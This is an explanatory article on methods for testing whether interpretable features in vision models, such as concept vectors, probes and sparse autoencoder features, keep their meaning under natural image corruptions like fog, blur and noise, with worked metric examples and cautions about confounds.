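# Stability of interpretable internal features under natural image corruptions

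## What are interpretable features, and what is a natural image corruption?

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs, for example, a label or a map of which pixels are road. It computes this output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and most of the intermediate numbers mean nothing to a human reader. Interpretable features are the parts of this internal activity that people can describe in words. For example, researchers have found single units that respond to dog snouts, and combinations of units that track stripes or blue feathers. Such features help engineers explain a prediction, look for biases and sometimes edit what the model does.

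Researchers usually find and name these features using clean photographs, but photographs taken in practice may also have motion blur or sensor noise, or be taken in fog or at dusk. A feature that represents grass in a photograph of a sunny lawn may represent something else, or nothing, when the lawn is foggy, whether or not the model still labels the image correctly.

### From pixels to activations

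A computer represents a colour photograph as a grid of numbers. A common size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, which gives 150,528 numbers. A vision model passes these through a stack of layers. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's outputs are its activation for that image, and they form a point in a space with one dimension per output.

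Convolutional networks slide small filters over the image, so each unit produces a coarse map of where it responds. Vision transformers instead cut the image into square patches and keep a vector for each one, often with an extra vector that summarises the whole image. With patches 16 pixels wide, a photograph of a dog on grass becomes 196 patch vectors, some covering grass, some fur and many a bit of both.

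A simple classifier can identify a photograph's category more easily from a network's later layers than from its earlier ones. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted such a classifier to successive layers of ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The classifier's error was 99% on raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The layers cannot add information about the photograph, but they rearrange what is already there into a form that a simple classifier can use.

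### Why researchers treat directions as concepts

A direction in activation space is a weighted combination of units, and some of the weights can be negative. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models store concepts as directions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) formalizes this by splitting a model into an encoder, which turns the image into a vector, and a head, which turns the vector into a class. A concept is then a vector in the encoder's output space, and one can compute how strongly any image expresses it.

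*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives three arguments for expecting this. A unit that compares its input with a template of weights responds more strongly the better the match. The next layer can pick out a concept stored along a direction in a single step, which it could not do with a more complicated code. And separate directions for separate concepts may help a model generalise beyond the neighbourhood of its training examples. A complication is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has units. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues showed that small artificial networks store extra concepts in this way, with some interference between them. A unit in such a network can respond to several unrelated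 things.

The hypothesis holds only partly for vision. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested 46 image encoders on changes such as clean to dirty and bright to dark. Within one kind of image, such as kitchens, they almost always found a consistent direction for each change. Across different kinds, the bright-to-dark direction carried over better than chance in 77% of comparisons, but the dry-to-wet direction did so in only 18%. They did not degrade any images, so this is indirect evidence at best. But if the direction for "wet" can differ between objects, we can't safely assume that the direction for "grass" is the same in sun and in fog.

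*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO, argues that concepts may be regions of activation space rather than directions. It also reports that some of DINO's concepts capture illumination or motion blur across the whole scene. So a model may have features for image corruptions as well as for the things in the picture.

### One photograph, five kinds of feature

Take the dog on grass again, and suppose someone wants to know what the model's activations contain about the grass.

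The simplest candidate for an interpretable feature is a single unit, or neuron, which is one coordinate axis in the language of directions. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) devised a test for whether a neuron detects a concept. They ran a large labelled image set through a convolutional network and marked the places where a given unit was in the top 0.5% of its activity. They then compared those places with masks of each concept and computed the intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Any unit scoring above 0.04 counted as a detector. For example, a grass detector is a unit whose strongest responses tend to fall on grass. The 0.04 threshold is low, but they report that the ranking of networks did not depend on it.

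Bau and colleagues also randomly rotated the 256-dimensional activation of one layer. The rotated layer supports exactly the same classifications as the original, but it had 80% fewer distinct detectors. Neurons are therefore not arbitrary directions. Because a layer can lose most of its interpretable units without losing any accuracy, a model's accuracy in bad weather doesn't prove that its features survived.

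A concept direction represents a concept that the user chooses. In the method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the user collects a few dozen photographs of grass and a set of random photographs, runs both through the model up to some layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the grass side. If $f(x)$ is the activation for the dog photograph and $v$ is the CAV, the product $f(x)\cdot v$ measures how far that activation lies in the grass direction.

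Finding grass in the activation doesn't show that the model uses it to recognise dogs. For that, Kim and colleagues introduced Testing with CAVs (TCAV). Let $h_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns the layer's activation into a score for class $k$. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is

$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

A positive value for "dog" means that a small step in the grass direction would raise the dog score. The TCAV score is the fraction of dog photographs with a positive value. Even a meaningless set of images produces some vector, so Kim and colleagues refit the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random photographs. They keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5.

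*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) notes that the classifiers underlying CAVs typically reach 80–95% accuracy, and shows that a CAV for one concept can also encode other concepts or depend on where in the image the concept appears. A CAV for grass, for example, may partly encode the colour green. Nobody would notice this on clean photographs of lawns, but fog washes out colour, which could weaken the CAV's response to grass that is still visible.

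Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no list of concepts in advance. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rewrite a frozen model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained one with 24,576 entries on patch activations from CLIP, a model that learned from images and accompanying text. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes a code $z$ and the decoder a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

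$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Training minimises the loss

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The squared distance penalizes reconstruction error, and the sum of the code's entries, weighted by $\lambda$, pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a sparse feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is its direction in activation space.

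A common variant, top-k, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of the code. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used it on language models because it sets the number of active features directly and avoids the penalty's effect of shrinking every active feature towards zero. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) applies top-k to vision models, with a ReLU before the selection. When an image is corrupted, a feature can drop out of a top-k code without weakening, because noise has strengthened another feature.

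For the dog photograph, an SAE turns each patch of lawn into a short list of active features, ideally including one whose strongest examples in other photographs all show grass. One can test this interpretation by switching the feature off. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "sand" feature in another vision model, DINOv2, a classifier applied to its patches relabelled the sand as earth and water and left the rest of the scene mostly unchanged. They describe similar control over grass, though the evidence is mostly worked examples. It is less clear whether sparse features in general are interpretable. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate a possible meaning for each feature from captions of image patches, and then to predict from that meaning where the feature would be active. The accuracy of those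 predictions did not correlate with the standard quality measures for SAEs, which also did not correlate with one another.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that reads a property off a frozen model's activations. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because they measure the model without affecting it. Given the dog photograph, a grass probe would return roughly a probability that grass is present. A probe is fitted the same way as a CAV, but one keeps the classifier's output instead of the direction perpendicular to its boundary. Sonthalia and colleagues point out that a classifier can separate two groups of activations even when no single direction takes one group to the other. So if a probe still detects grass in fog, the grass direction may still have changed.

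A concept bottleneck model (CBM) uses named concepts to predict the label. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes the model as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ scores a fixed list of concepts and $f$ predicts the label from those scores alone. For the dog, $g$ might give high scores to "grass", "fur" and "four legs", and $f$ would turn them into "dog". A user who sees that $g$ missed the fur can correct that score and let $f$ recompute the label. One can train $g$ and $f$ independently, sequentially or jointly. On a task with 200 bird species and 112 attributes such as wing colour, the joint version got 3.1% of attributes wrong, against 9.3% for linear probes on an ordinary network, but its species error was higher, at 19.9% against 17.5%. A probe plays no part in the network's prediction, so it can fail in fog while the label stays right. Because a CBM predicts the label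 only from its concept scores, a corruption that changes those scores can also change the prediction.

### What counts as a natural corruption

A natural image corruption degrades an image without changing its correct label, and it isn't designed to fool a model. Most research on these corruptions takes its examples from ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this dataset, which was built by applying 15 algorithmic corruptions to ImageNet's validation images.

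| Family | Corruption types | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Bad focus, textured windows, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting and object colour, local stretching, upsampling, compression |

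Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could, so that no two images share the same fog. They ask researchers to use the images only for testing, and they summarise a classifier's results in a score called mean corruption error. The design is most useful for studying features because every corrupted image has a clean original, so researchers can compare the same feature on the same photograph with and without snow, for example.

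"Natural" describes this collection only loosely, since it includes JPEG compression and its fog is a computer-generated texture. Low light is not a separate corruption type and is represented mainly by the noise it causes. The guarantee that corruptions preserve an image's label also doesn't extend to everything in the image. A dog is still recognizable as a dog at severity 5, but heavy snow may hide the grass around it, in which case a drop in a grass feature's activation is correct.

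Corruptions differ from adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that someone computes in order to make a particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast in two formulas. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with label $y$, and corruptions $c$ drawn from a set $C$, corruption robustness is an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over all perturbations $\delta$ smaller than some budget $b$:

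$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

Unlike an adversarial attack, fog is not designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. A feature that an attacker can push to any value may remain stable in ordinary bad weather, so results on adversarial attacks do not establish whether features are stable under natural corruptions.

Corruptions also differ from new kinds of object. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while the relation of labels to inputs, $P(C\mid X)$, stays the same, and they use ImageNet-C as an example. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes semantic shift as the appearance of classes that were absent from the training data. For a model trained only on animals, a picture of a dog in fog is an example of covariate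 shift, and a picture of a tractor is an example of semantic shift.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, counts a blurry photo of a dog as in-distribution and expects a model to still recognise the dog. By this standard, a detector should flag the tractor but not the blurry dog. Someone who wants to know when the camera lens has iced over would want both flagged, so a detector that is good by one standard can be bad by the other.

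### Why the question matters

An explanation that changes with the weather can mislead its reader. Suppose a tool reports that a model recognised a dog by its fur in clear air and by the grass in mist, with nothing else different. The model may have changed what it relies on, or the "fur" feature may have stopped tracking fur, and the reader cannot tell which from the report. Koh and colleagues similarly argue that if a CBM's concept scores are inaccurate, correcting them by hand should not be expected to give meaningful results. Hendrycks and Dietterich also warned that perturbations might destabilise methods for explaining decisions and visualising features.

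A change inside the model might also reveal trouble before the output does, since thousands of activations may shift while the label is still "dog". There is some reason to think these shifts could serve as a warning. Wang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to produce activations of smaller overall size, and that detectors sensitive to this size did best across their tests. But those tests involved new classes, and fog may not have the same effect.

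Someone reading explanations wants the grass feature to stay stable in fog, while someone building an alarm wants some feature to change, preferably early. Both could get what they want if the features that change are different ones, such as the illumination and blur concepts in DINO.

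## How can one tell whether a feature has kept its meaning?

An engineer may want to know whether a model's grass feature still works in fog. Researchers use "instability" for at least three different problems, and a feature can have any one of them without the others.

The feature's activity may change on the same image, for example from 3 on a photograph of a lawn to 2 on the foggy version, while the feature still responds only to grass. The best direction for the concept may also change, so a new CAV fitted to foggy photographs of grass may point elsewhere. Or the feature may come to respond to something else, such as any pale green region. This change of meaning is the most serious, and measuring activity alone can miss it, since the feature might be at 3 on both photographs for different reasons.

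### Comparing activity on the same image

Activity is the easiest of these to measure, because it needs no labels. Let $z$ be the list of feature activities on a clean image and $z'$ the list on its corrupted version. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(z,z') = \frac{z\cdot z'}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z'\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two lists of feature activations equals 1 when the lists are proportional, so it does not detect a uniform weakening. If fog halves every activation, the cosine similarity is still 1.

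The Jaccard overlap compares only which features or concepts are active. If $A$ is the active set on the clean image and $A'$ the active set on the corrupted one,

$$J = \frac{|A\cap A'|}{|A\cup A'|}$$

This measure ignores activation strength and requires a rule for what counts as active. Zero is a natural threshold for a sparse autoencoder, whose codes are mostly exact zeros. For the concept scores of a concept bottleneck model (CBM), someone has to choose a threshold.

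Heavy snow alters an image more than light blur does, so it can also help to divide the feature change by the input change. With $I$ and $I'$ for the clean and corrupted pixels,

$$R = \frac{\lVert z'-z\rVert / \lVert z\rVert}{\lVert I'-I\rVert / \lVert I\rVert}$$

A ratio of 2 means that the relative change in the features was twice the relative change in the pixels. But pixel distance is a poor guide to how much a corruption hides. Brightening a photograph changes every pixel and may hide nothing, while a blur that removes the texture of grass can change the pixels only slightly.

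For example, a model with six features might have activations (3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0) on a clean photograph of a dog on a lawn and (2, 1, 1, 0, 2, 0) on the same photograph with fog added. The dot product of the two lists is 9 and their lengths are √15 and √10, so their cosine similarity is about 0.73. Five features are active in at least one list and three are active in both, so the Jaccard overlap is 0.6. The difference between the lists has length √7, which is 68% of the clean length. If the fog changed the pixels by 30%, the ratio of feature change to pixel change is about 2.3.

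That looks like considerable damage. But suppose the fifth feature means "haze". Its rise from 0 to 2 is then exactly what it should do, and the other five features have changed much less:

| Measure | All six features | Without "haze" |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Relative feature change | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Feature change ÷ input change | 2.3 | 1.5 |

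A feature should change when, and only when, the thing it represents changes, so perfect invariance is the wrong target. For example, if a model's feature activations for a clear image and a hazy version of it had a cosine similarity of 1, its haze feature would not be working.

The fourth feature, which fell from 1 to 0, is harder to judge. If it stands for flowers at the back of the lawn, the fall is correct if the fog has hidden them and a failure if they are still visible. If the features come from a top-k SAE that keeps four entries, the haze feature may instead have displaced the flower feature. The cosine and overlap are the same in all three cases.

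It helps to follow one feature over many image patches instead of averaging over all features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives an expression for comparing two features from separately trained SAEs. When both sets of activities come from the same feature of the same SAE, one clean and one corrupted, it reduces to

$$\frac{\sum (z'-z)^2}{\sum z^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2r\rho$$

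Here $z$ and $z'$ are vectors of the feature's activities on each patch of the clean and corrupted images, $r$ is the norm of $z'$ divided by the norm of $z$, and $\rho$ is their cosine similarity. A feature that fires on the same patches at half strength has $r=0.5$ and $\rho=1$, for an error of 0.25. One that fires at the same overall strength but on none of the same patches has $r=1$ and $\rho=0$, for an error of 2. Reporting $r$ and $\rho$ separately shows whether a feature has weakened or now fires on different patches.

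Some studies compare whole activations and not named features. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran satellite and aerial images through 16 image encoders after adding synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. Besides the paired cosine, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the arrangement of a whole set of images:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert \tilde Y^{\top}\tilde X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \tilde X^{\top}\tilde X\rVert_F\,\lVert \tilde Y^{\top}\tilde Y\rVert_F}$$

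$X$ and $Y$ hold the clean and corrupted activations, one row per image. A tilde means that each column's average has been subtracted, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA can stay high even when every image's activations have moved, as long as the images keep their relative positions. The researchers also computed the participation ratio, $(\sum_k\lambda_k)^2/\sum_k\lambda_k^2$, where the $\lambda_k$ are the squared singular values of the activation matrix. This ratio estimates how many dimensions carry appreciable variance, so a fall means that the activations have collapsed onto fewer dimensions.

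None of these shows that named features have survived. Rotating the activation space does not change CKA, so CKA would stay at 1 under the rotation that removed most of the concept detectors from Bau and colleagues' network. Activations can also move little and still lose information. In tests by Lehmann and colleagues, activations moved less in encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images than in encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs (CKA of about 0.82 against 0.61), but the satellite and aerial encoders lost just as much of the information needed for the task.

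### Testing whether a concept direction still works

Labels make a more direct test possible. Train a linear probe $g$ on clean activations, leave it unchanged, and run it on corrupted images $I'_i$ with labels $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[g(f(I'_i)) = y_i\big]$$

Lehmann and colleagues tested probes that classify whole scenes on both clean and corrupted images. Average accuracy across 16 encoders fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 under cloud and 0.66 under motion blur, both at severity 3. The same test would work with a probe for grass.

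A fall in a probe's accuracy can mean that the activations no longer contain the concept, or that they contain it in a form the original probe doesn't detect. One can train a second probe on corrupted images and test it on other corrupted images. If it succeeds, the information is still there. The original probe's direction may still be good too, because fog can shift every activation by a similar amount and leave only the threshold in the wrong place. To check, one can measure how often the original probe scores a random foggy image with grass higher than a random foggy image without it, which doesn't depend on the threshold. If the second probe also fails, the model has probably lost the concept, unless the fog is so thick that people can't see the grass either.

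For a CAV, the equivalent test is to fit it again on corrupted images and compute the cosine between the old and new vectors. The choice of negative examples matters a great deal here. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, study a simple CAV that is the average activation of the concept images minus the average activation of the others. Its expected value is $\mu_2-\mu_1$, where $\mu_2$ is the mean for the concept and $\mu_1$ the mean for everything else. Now suppose fog adds the same vector $d$ to every activation. Foggy grass against clean random photographs gives

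$$(\mu_2+d)-\mu_1 = (\mu_2-\mu_1)+d$$

which is a mixture of grass and fog. Foggy grass against foggy random photographs gives $(\mu_2+d)-(\mu_1+d)=\mu_2-\mu_1$, the original grass direction. An experimenter who corrupts only the positive examples would report that the grass direction had changed, although in this example it hasn't.

An early attempt to put a number on the stability of concept directions came from Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*. They were concerned with automated driving, where an inspector should get similar concept vectors each time from the same network and data. Their score is a product:

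$$S = \text{separability} \times \text{consistency}$$

Separability is the average F1 score of the CAV as a classifier, which combines how many concept images it finds with how many of its detections are right. Consistency is the average cosine between the CAVs from $N$ separate fits:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j<i}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

The study used 15 fits on each of six convolutional networks. The results supported multiplying consistency by F1 score, because a CAV can be highly repeatable but poor at finding the concept. In the last ResNet-50 layer tested, CAVs that kept only spatial position and averaged away the channels had a consistency of 0.976 but an F1 score of 0.423. The most stable version overall averaged over positions and kept the channels.

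Mikriukov and colleagues varied the initialisation and training samples but did not corrupt the images, so their scores don't directly measure the effect of fog. One can easily adapt their method by computing the cosine between a direction fitted on clean images and one fitted on foggy images, then comparing it with the cosine between two clean fits. The clean baseline is necessary because many directions can separate the same two groups in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so even two clean fits may have only a modest cosine.

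### Judging what the feature responds to

Checking whether a feature has kept its meaning requires comparing its activity with what is in the picture. If a dataset has masks for each concept, one can repeat the Network Dissection test on the corrupted images and see whether the grass unit's activity still overlaps with the grass. Masks drawn on clean photographs remain usable for fog or noise, which do not move anything, but are less usable for elastic distortion, which shifts parts of the image.

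Without masks, a person or a vision-language model can look at the image with the active region marked and judge whether the feature's name fits. The judge should also see images where the feature is inactive, which are just as important. Otherwise a grass feature that has stopped responding to nine lawns out of ten would get a perfect score for correctly marking the grass in the tenth. With paired images, the judge can check the clean original for grass, then check whether the grass is still visible in the corrupted version. A model used as judge may misread foggy images, so people should check a sample of its answers.

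Judging whether features have kept their meaning has been hard to do on a large scale. Mikriukov and colleagues inspected 30 concepts that an algorithm had extracted from an object detector, then selected three and labelled them "legs", "head" and "torso". Li could not determine whether matching features in two SAEs keep the same name, because the available object annotations provided names for too few features.

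Automatic naming takes less effort but is easier to fool. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on randomly initialised networks still received plausible explanations. An automatic judge may well also find a sensible name for a feature whose meaning fog has disrupted. The judge should therefore also be tested on decoys, such as names that belong to other features. If it accepts the wrong names nearly as often as the right ones, its approval is little evidence that a feature has kept its meaning.

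### Sparse autoencoders differ even on clean images

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random seeds learn different features. When clean and foggy images pass through the same fixed SAE, the seed cannot cause any difference between their feature activations. The seed becomes a confounder when a researcher trains a second SAE on foggy images, or on a fine-tuned model, and looks for the first SAE's features in it.

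Li measured how large the differences can be in vision models, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and text. Li paired the features of two SAEs so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall, then removed a feature from the model's activations, separately removed its partner, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the distance between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. When Li shuffled the pairs, none passed.

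If a fog study found that 60% of features had no working counterpart in an SAE trained on foggy images, the result would be hard to interpret, because the equivalent figure in Li's three settings ranged from 30% to 88% without fog. The study would need to train another SAE on clean images with a new seed and measure how many features had no working counterpart there. Only the loss beyond that baseline could be attributed to the fog.

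Similar decoder directions are also weak evidence that two features have the same function. Li made copies of SAEs in which every feature kept its decoder direction but received another feature's encoder weights, so it fired on different patches. Each feature and its copy had a direction cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

However, a feature that fails to reappear isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the others. Many features reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Yet the features in this smaller group together spanned much the same region of activation space from run to run, so the SAEs seem to have divided a shared region in different ways. In a fog study, a researcher who compares features only one by one could mistake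 a different division of the same region for a loss of information.

A method can also make features look stable without making them better. Archetypal SAEs, which tie their dictionary directions to the training data, seemed to make features depend less on the random seed. *Ablating Archetypes*, a 2026 paper, attributes this to starting every run from the same points. On DINOv2, the disagreement score between runs was 0.433 for an ordinary SAE with random starting points, 0.243 for the archetypal SAE, and 0.068 for an ordinary SAE with the shared starting points. The same thing could happen in a fog study if the researcher starts the SAE for foggy images from the one trained on clean images. The features might then agree because training had not moved them far.

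### Concept directions and TCAV scores vary from sample to sample

A CAV depends on which random photographs the user happens to draw as negatives. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out by how much. They hold the concept images fixed, draw $N$ random ones, and fit the CAV $\beta_N$ by logistic regression. Under fairly mild conditions, they prove that

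$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N-\beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma)$$

where $\beta_\infty$ is the vector that the fits settle on as $N$ grows. The variance of the CAV, summed over its entries, therefore falls as $1/N$, and ten times as many random images reduce it to a tenth. Their experiments with stripes, zigzags and dots in ResNet-50 agree with this, as do those on three other vision networks.

Adding random images removes only part of the uncertainty, because the concept images are a sample too. Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of the difference-of-means CAV as $\Sigma_1/n_1+\Sigma_2/n_2$, where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the covariances of the random and concept activations and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the corresponding numbers of images. With 50 photographs of grass, the second term stays at $\Sigma_2/50$ however many random photographs the user adds. Using clean and foggy versions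 of the same photographs at least keeps the choice of photographs the same in both fits.

TCAV scores are less stable than the CAVs they come from because they count only the sign of each image's sensitivity. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) model an image's measured sensitivity as normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$. The probability that it is positive is then $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the concept has no effect, $\mu$ is 0 and this probability is one half for every $N$, so the sign stays random even as the measured sensitivity approaches zero. Averaging over the images of a class does not remove this randomness, because they all share one CAV and Wenkmann and Garreau find that the signs for borderline images remain correlated. They warn that a user could get a score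 of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, so a drop of that size in fog may not be caused by the fog.

The two groups disagree about the remedy. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the TCAV score over $s$ separate sets of random images, which reduces its variance as $1/s$. Schnoor and colleagues object that dividing a fixed supply of images makes each CAV noisier and pulls the average towards 0.5. They would use all the images for one CAV and replace each vote with a smooth score:

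$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is the sensitivity for image $i$, $\tau_i$ is its standard deviation over repeated draws of the CAV, and $\kappa$ controls how sharp the vote is. With $\kappa=1$, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the measurement and no prior preference. The score has the same expected value as an average over $s$ sets and no larger variance when $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$, at least under the assumed model.

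The smooth score varies less than the hard vote, but it doesn't make a neutral concept stable. With $\kappa=1$ and no true effect, the score for a single image is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the hard vote. Using more random images does not lower it further. A fog study would do better to report the sensitivities and their spread over repeated draws than to compare one TCAV score from clean images with one from foggy images.

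### A few huge activations can dominate the score

Reconstruction error measures whether an SAE's dictionary still describes the model's activations. The usual form is the fraction of variance unexplained. With $a$ for an activation, $\hat a$ for its reconstruction and $\bar a$ for the mean activation,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert a-\bar a\rVert^2}$$

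A higher fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on foggy images suggests that the activations contain something the dictionary lacks. But FVU is the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations, and that variance also depends on the images. If fog makes scenes look alike and halves the variance, FVU doubles even though the error is the same, so it helps to report both the error and the variance.

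A low FVU is also weak evidence that an SAE's features are meaningful. As a control, Li trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. At layer 6 of DINOv2, these SAEs left only 18.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.5% for ordinary SAEs, though they needed about twice as many active features.

Huge activations make matters worse. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a few enormous values put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. If $w_1$ is that direction's share, the score splits into two parts:

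$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{1} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is nearly zero. Errors in all other directions are multiplied by the small factor $1-w_1$, so they barely affect the total. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the paper's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

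Cosine similarity has the same weakness. Adding a seventh unit to the lawn example, with a value of 30 in both clear air and fog, raises the cosine from 0.73 to 0.996, although the other six have changed as much as before.

Delisle and Tan did not test vision models, but they cite work showing that vision transformers also produce unusually large activations, on background patches. Fog makes more of a picture look like plain background, so it might well affect these patches in particular. Computing FVU and cosine both with and without the dominant direction is a sensible precaution. Features also need to be chosen carefully, because a study that follows only the "most important" ones may end up with the least reproducible. In the affected language models, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal did most damage had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features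 chosen at random.

### Baselines and matched comparisons

A cosine of 0.73 between the clear and foggy lawn is hard to interpret without baselines from clean photographs. One baseline measures the effect of a harmless change, such as moving the crop by a few pixels or taking a second photograph a moment later. Running the identical photograph twice would not work, because a fixed model gives identical activations and a cosine of 1. The other baseline compares unrelated clean photographs. If harmless changes give 0.75 and unrelated photographs 0.20, fog has altered the activations barely more than a harmless change does. If the two figures are 0.99 and 0.70, the foggy lawn is hardly more like the clear one than like a random photograph. Lehmann and colleagues compared random halves of the clean test activations to establish a noise floor for their own measures.

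*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares SAE codes for matching patches of clean and blurred images, in an ordinary vision transformer and in one fine-tuned on blur. The cosine similarities had nearly the same distribution in both models, so Gao and colleagues suggest that the gain in robustness may not come from fundamentally different representations. They could be right, but they give no clean baseline, and the distributions would also look alike if a few features active on almost every patch dominated the cosine.

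Comparisons between SAEs also need matched sparsity. If two top-k codes each have $k$ active features and share $m$ of them, their Jaccard overlap is $m/(2k-m)$. Swapping a single feature lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.6 when $k$ is 4, but only to 0.94 when $k$ is 32. A denser SAE can therefore look more robust even when the same number of features has changed. With a ReLU SAE, the number of active features can rise or fall under noise, so a study should report that number alongside the overlap.

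Sparsity also affects comparisons between dictionaries, but in the opposite direction. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained top-k SAEs on a small language model from three seeds. About 64% of features had a close match in both other runs at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and only 3% at $k=256$. Stability also rose with training length. Among features that matched in either both other runs or neither, 15% were stable after training on 50 million words and word fragments, and 76% after a billion. If an SAE trained on foggy images is denser or less thoroughly trained than one trained on clean images, few of their features may match for reasons unrelated to fog. Lim and colleagues also checked that matched features fire on the same pieces of text, and vision studies could do the same with image patches.

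Finally, a study that relates feature drift to mistakes has to hold corruption severity fixed. Stronger fog usually causes more drift and more errors, so the two will rise together even if the drift doesn't cause the errors. A feature that correctly detects haze would then look like a cause of the model's mistakes. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026), which measures drift in a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, therefore also tests the relationship within each severity level.

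## Do sparse autoencoder features survive corruption?

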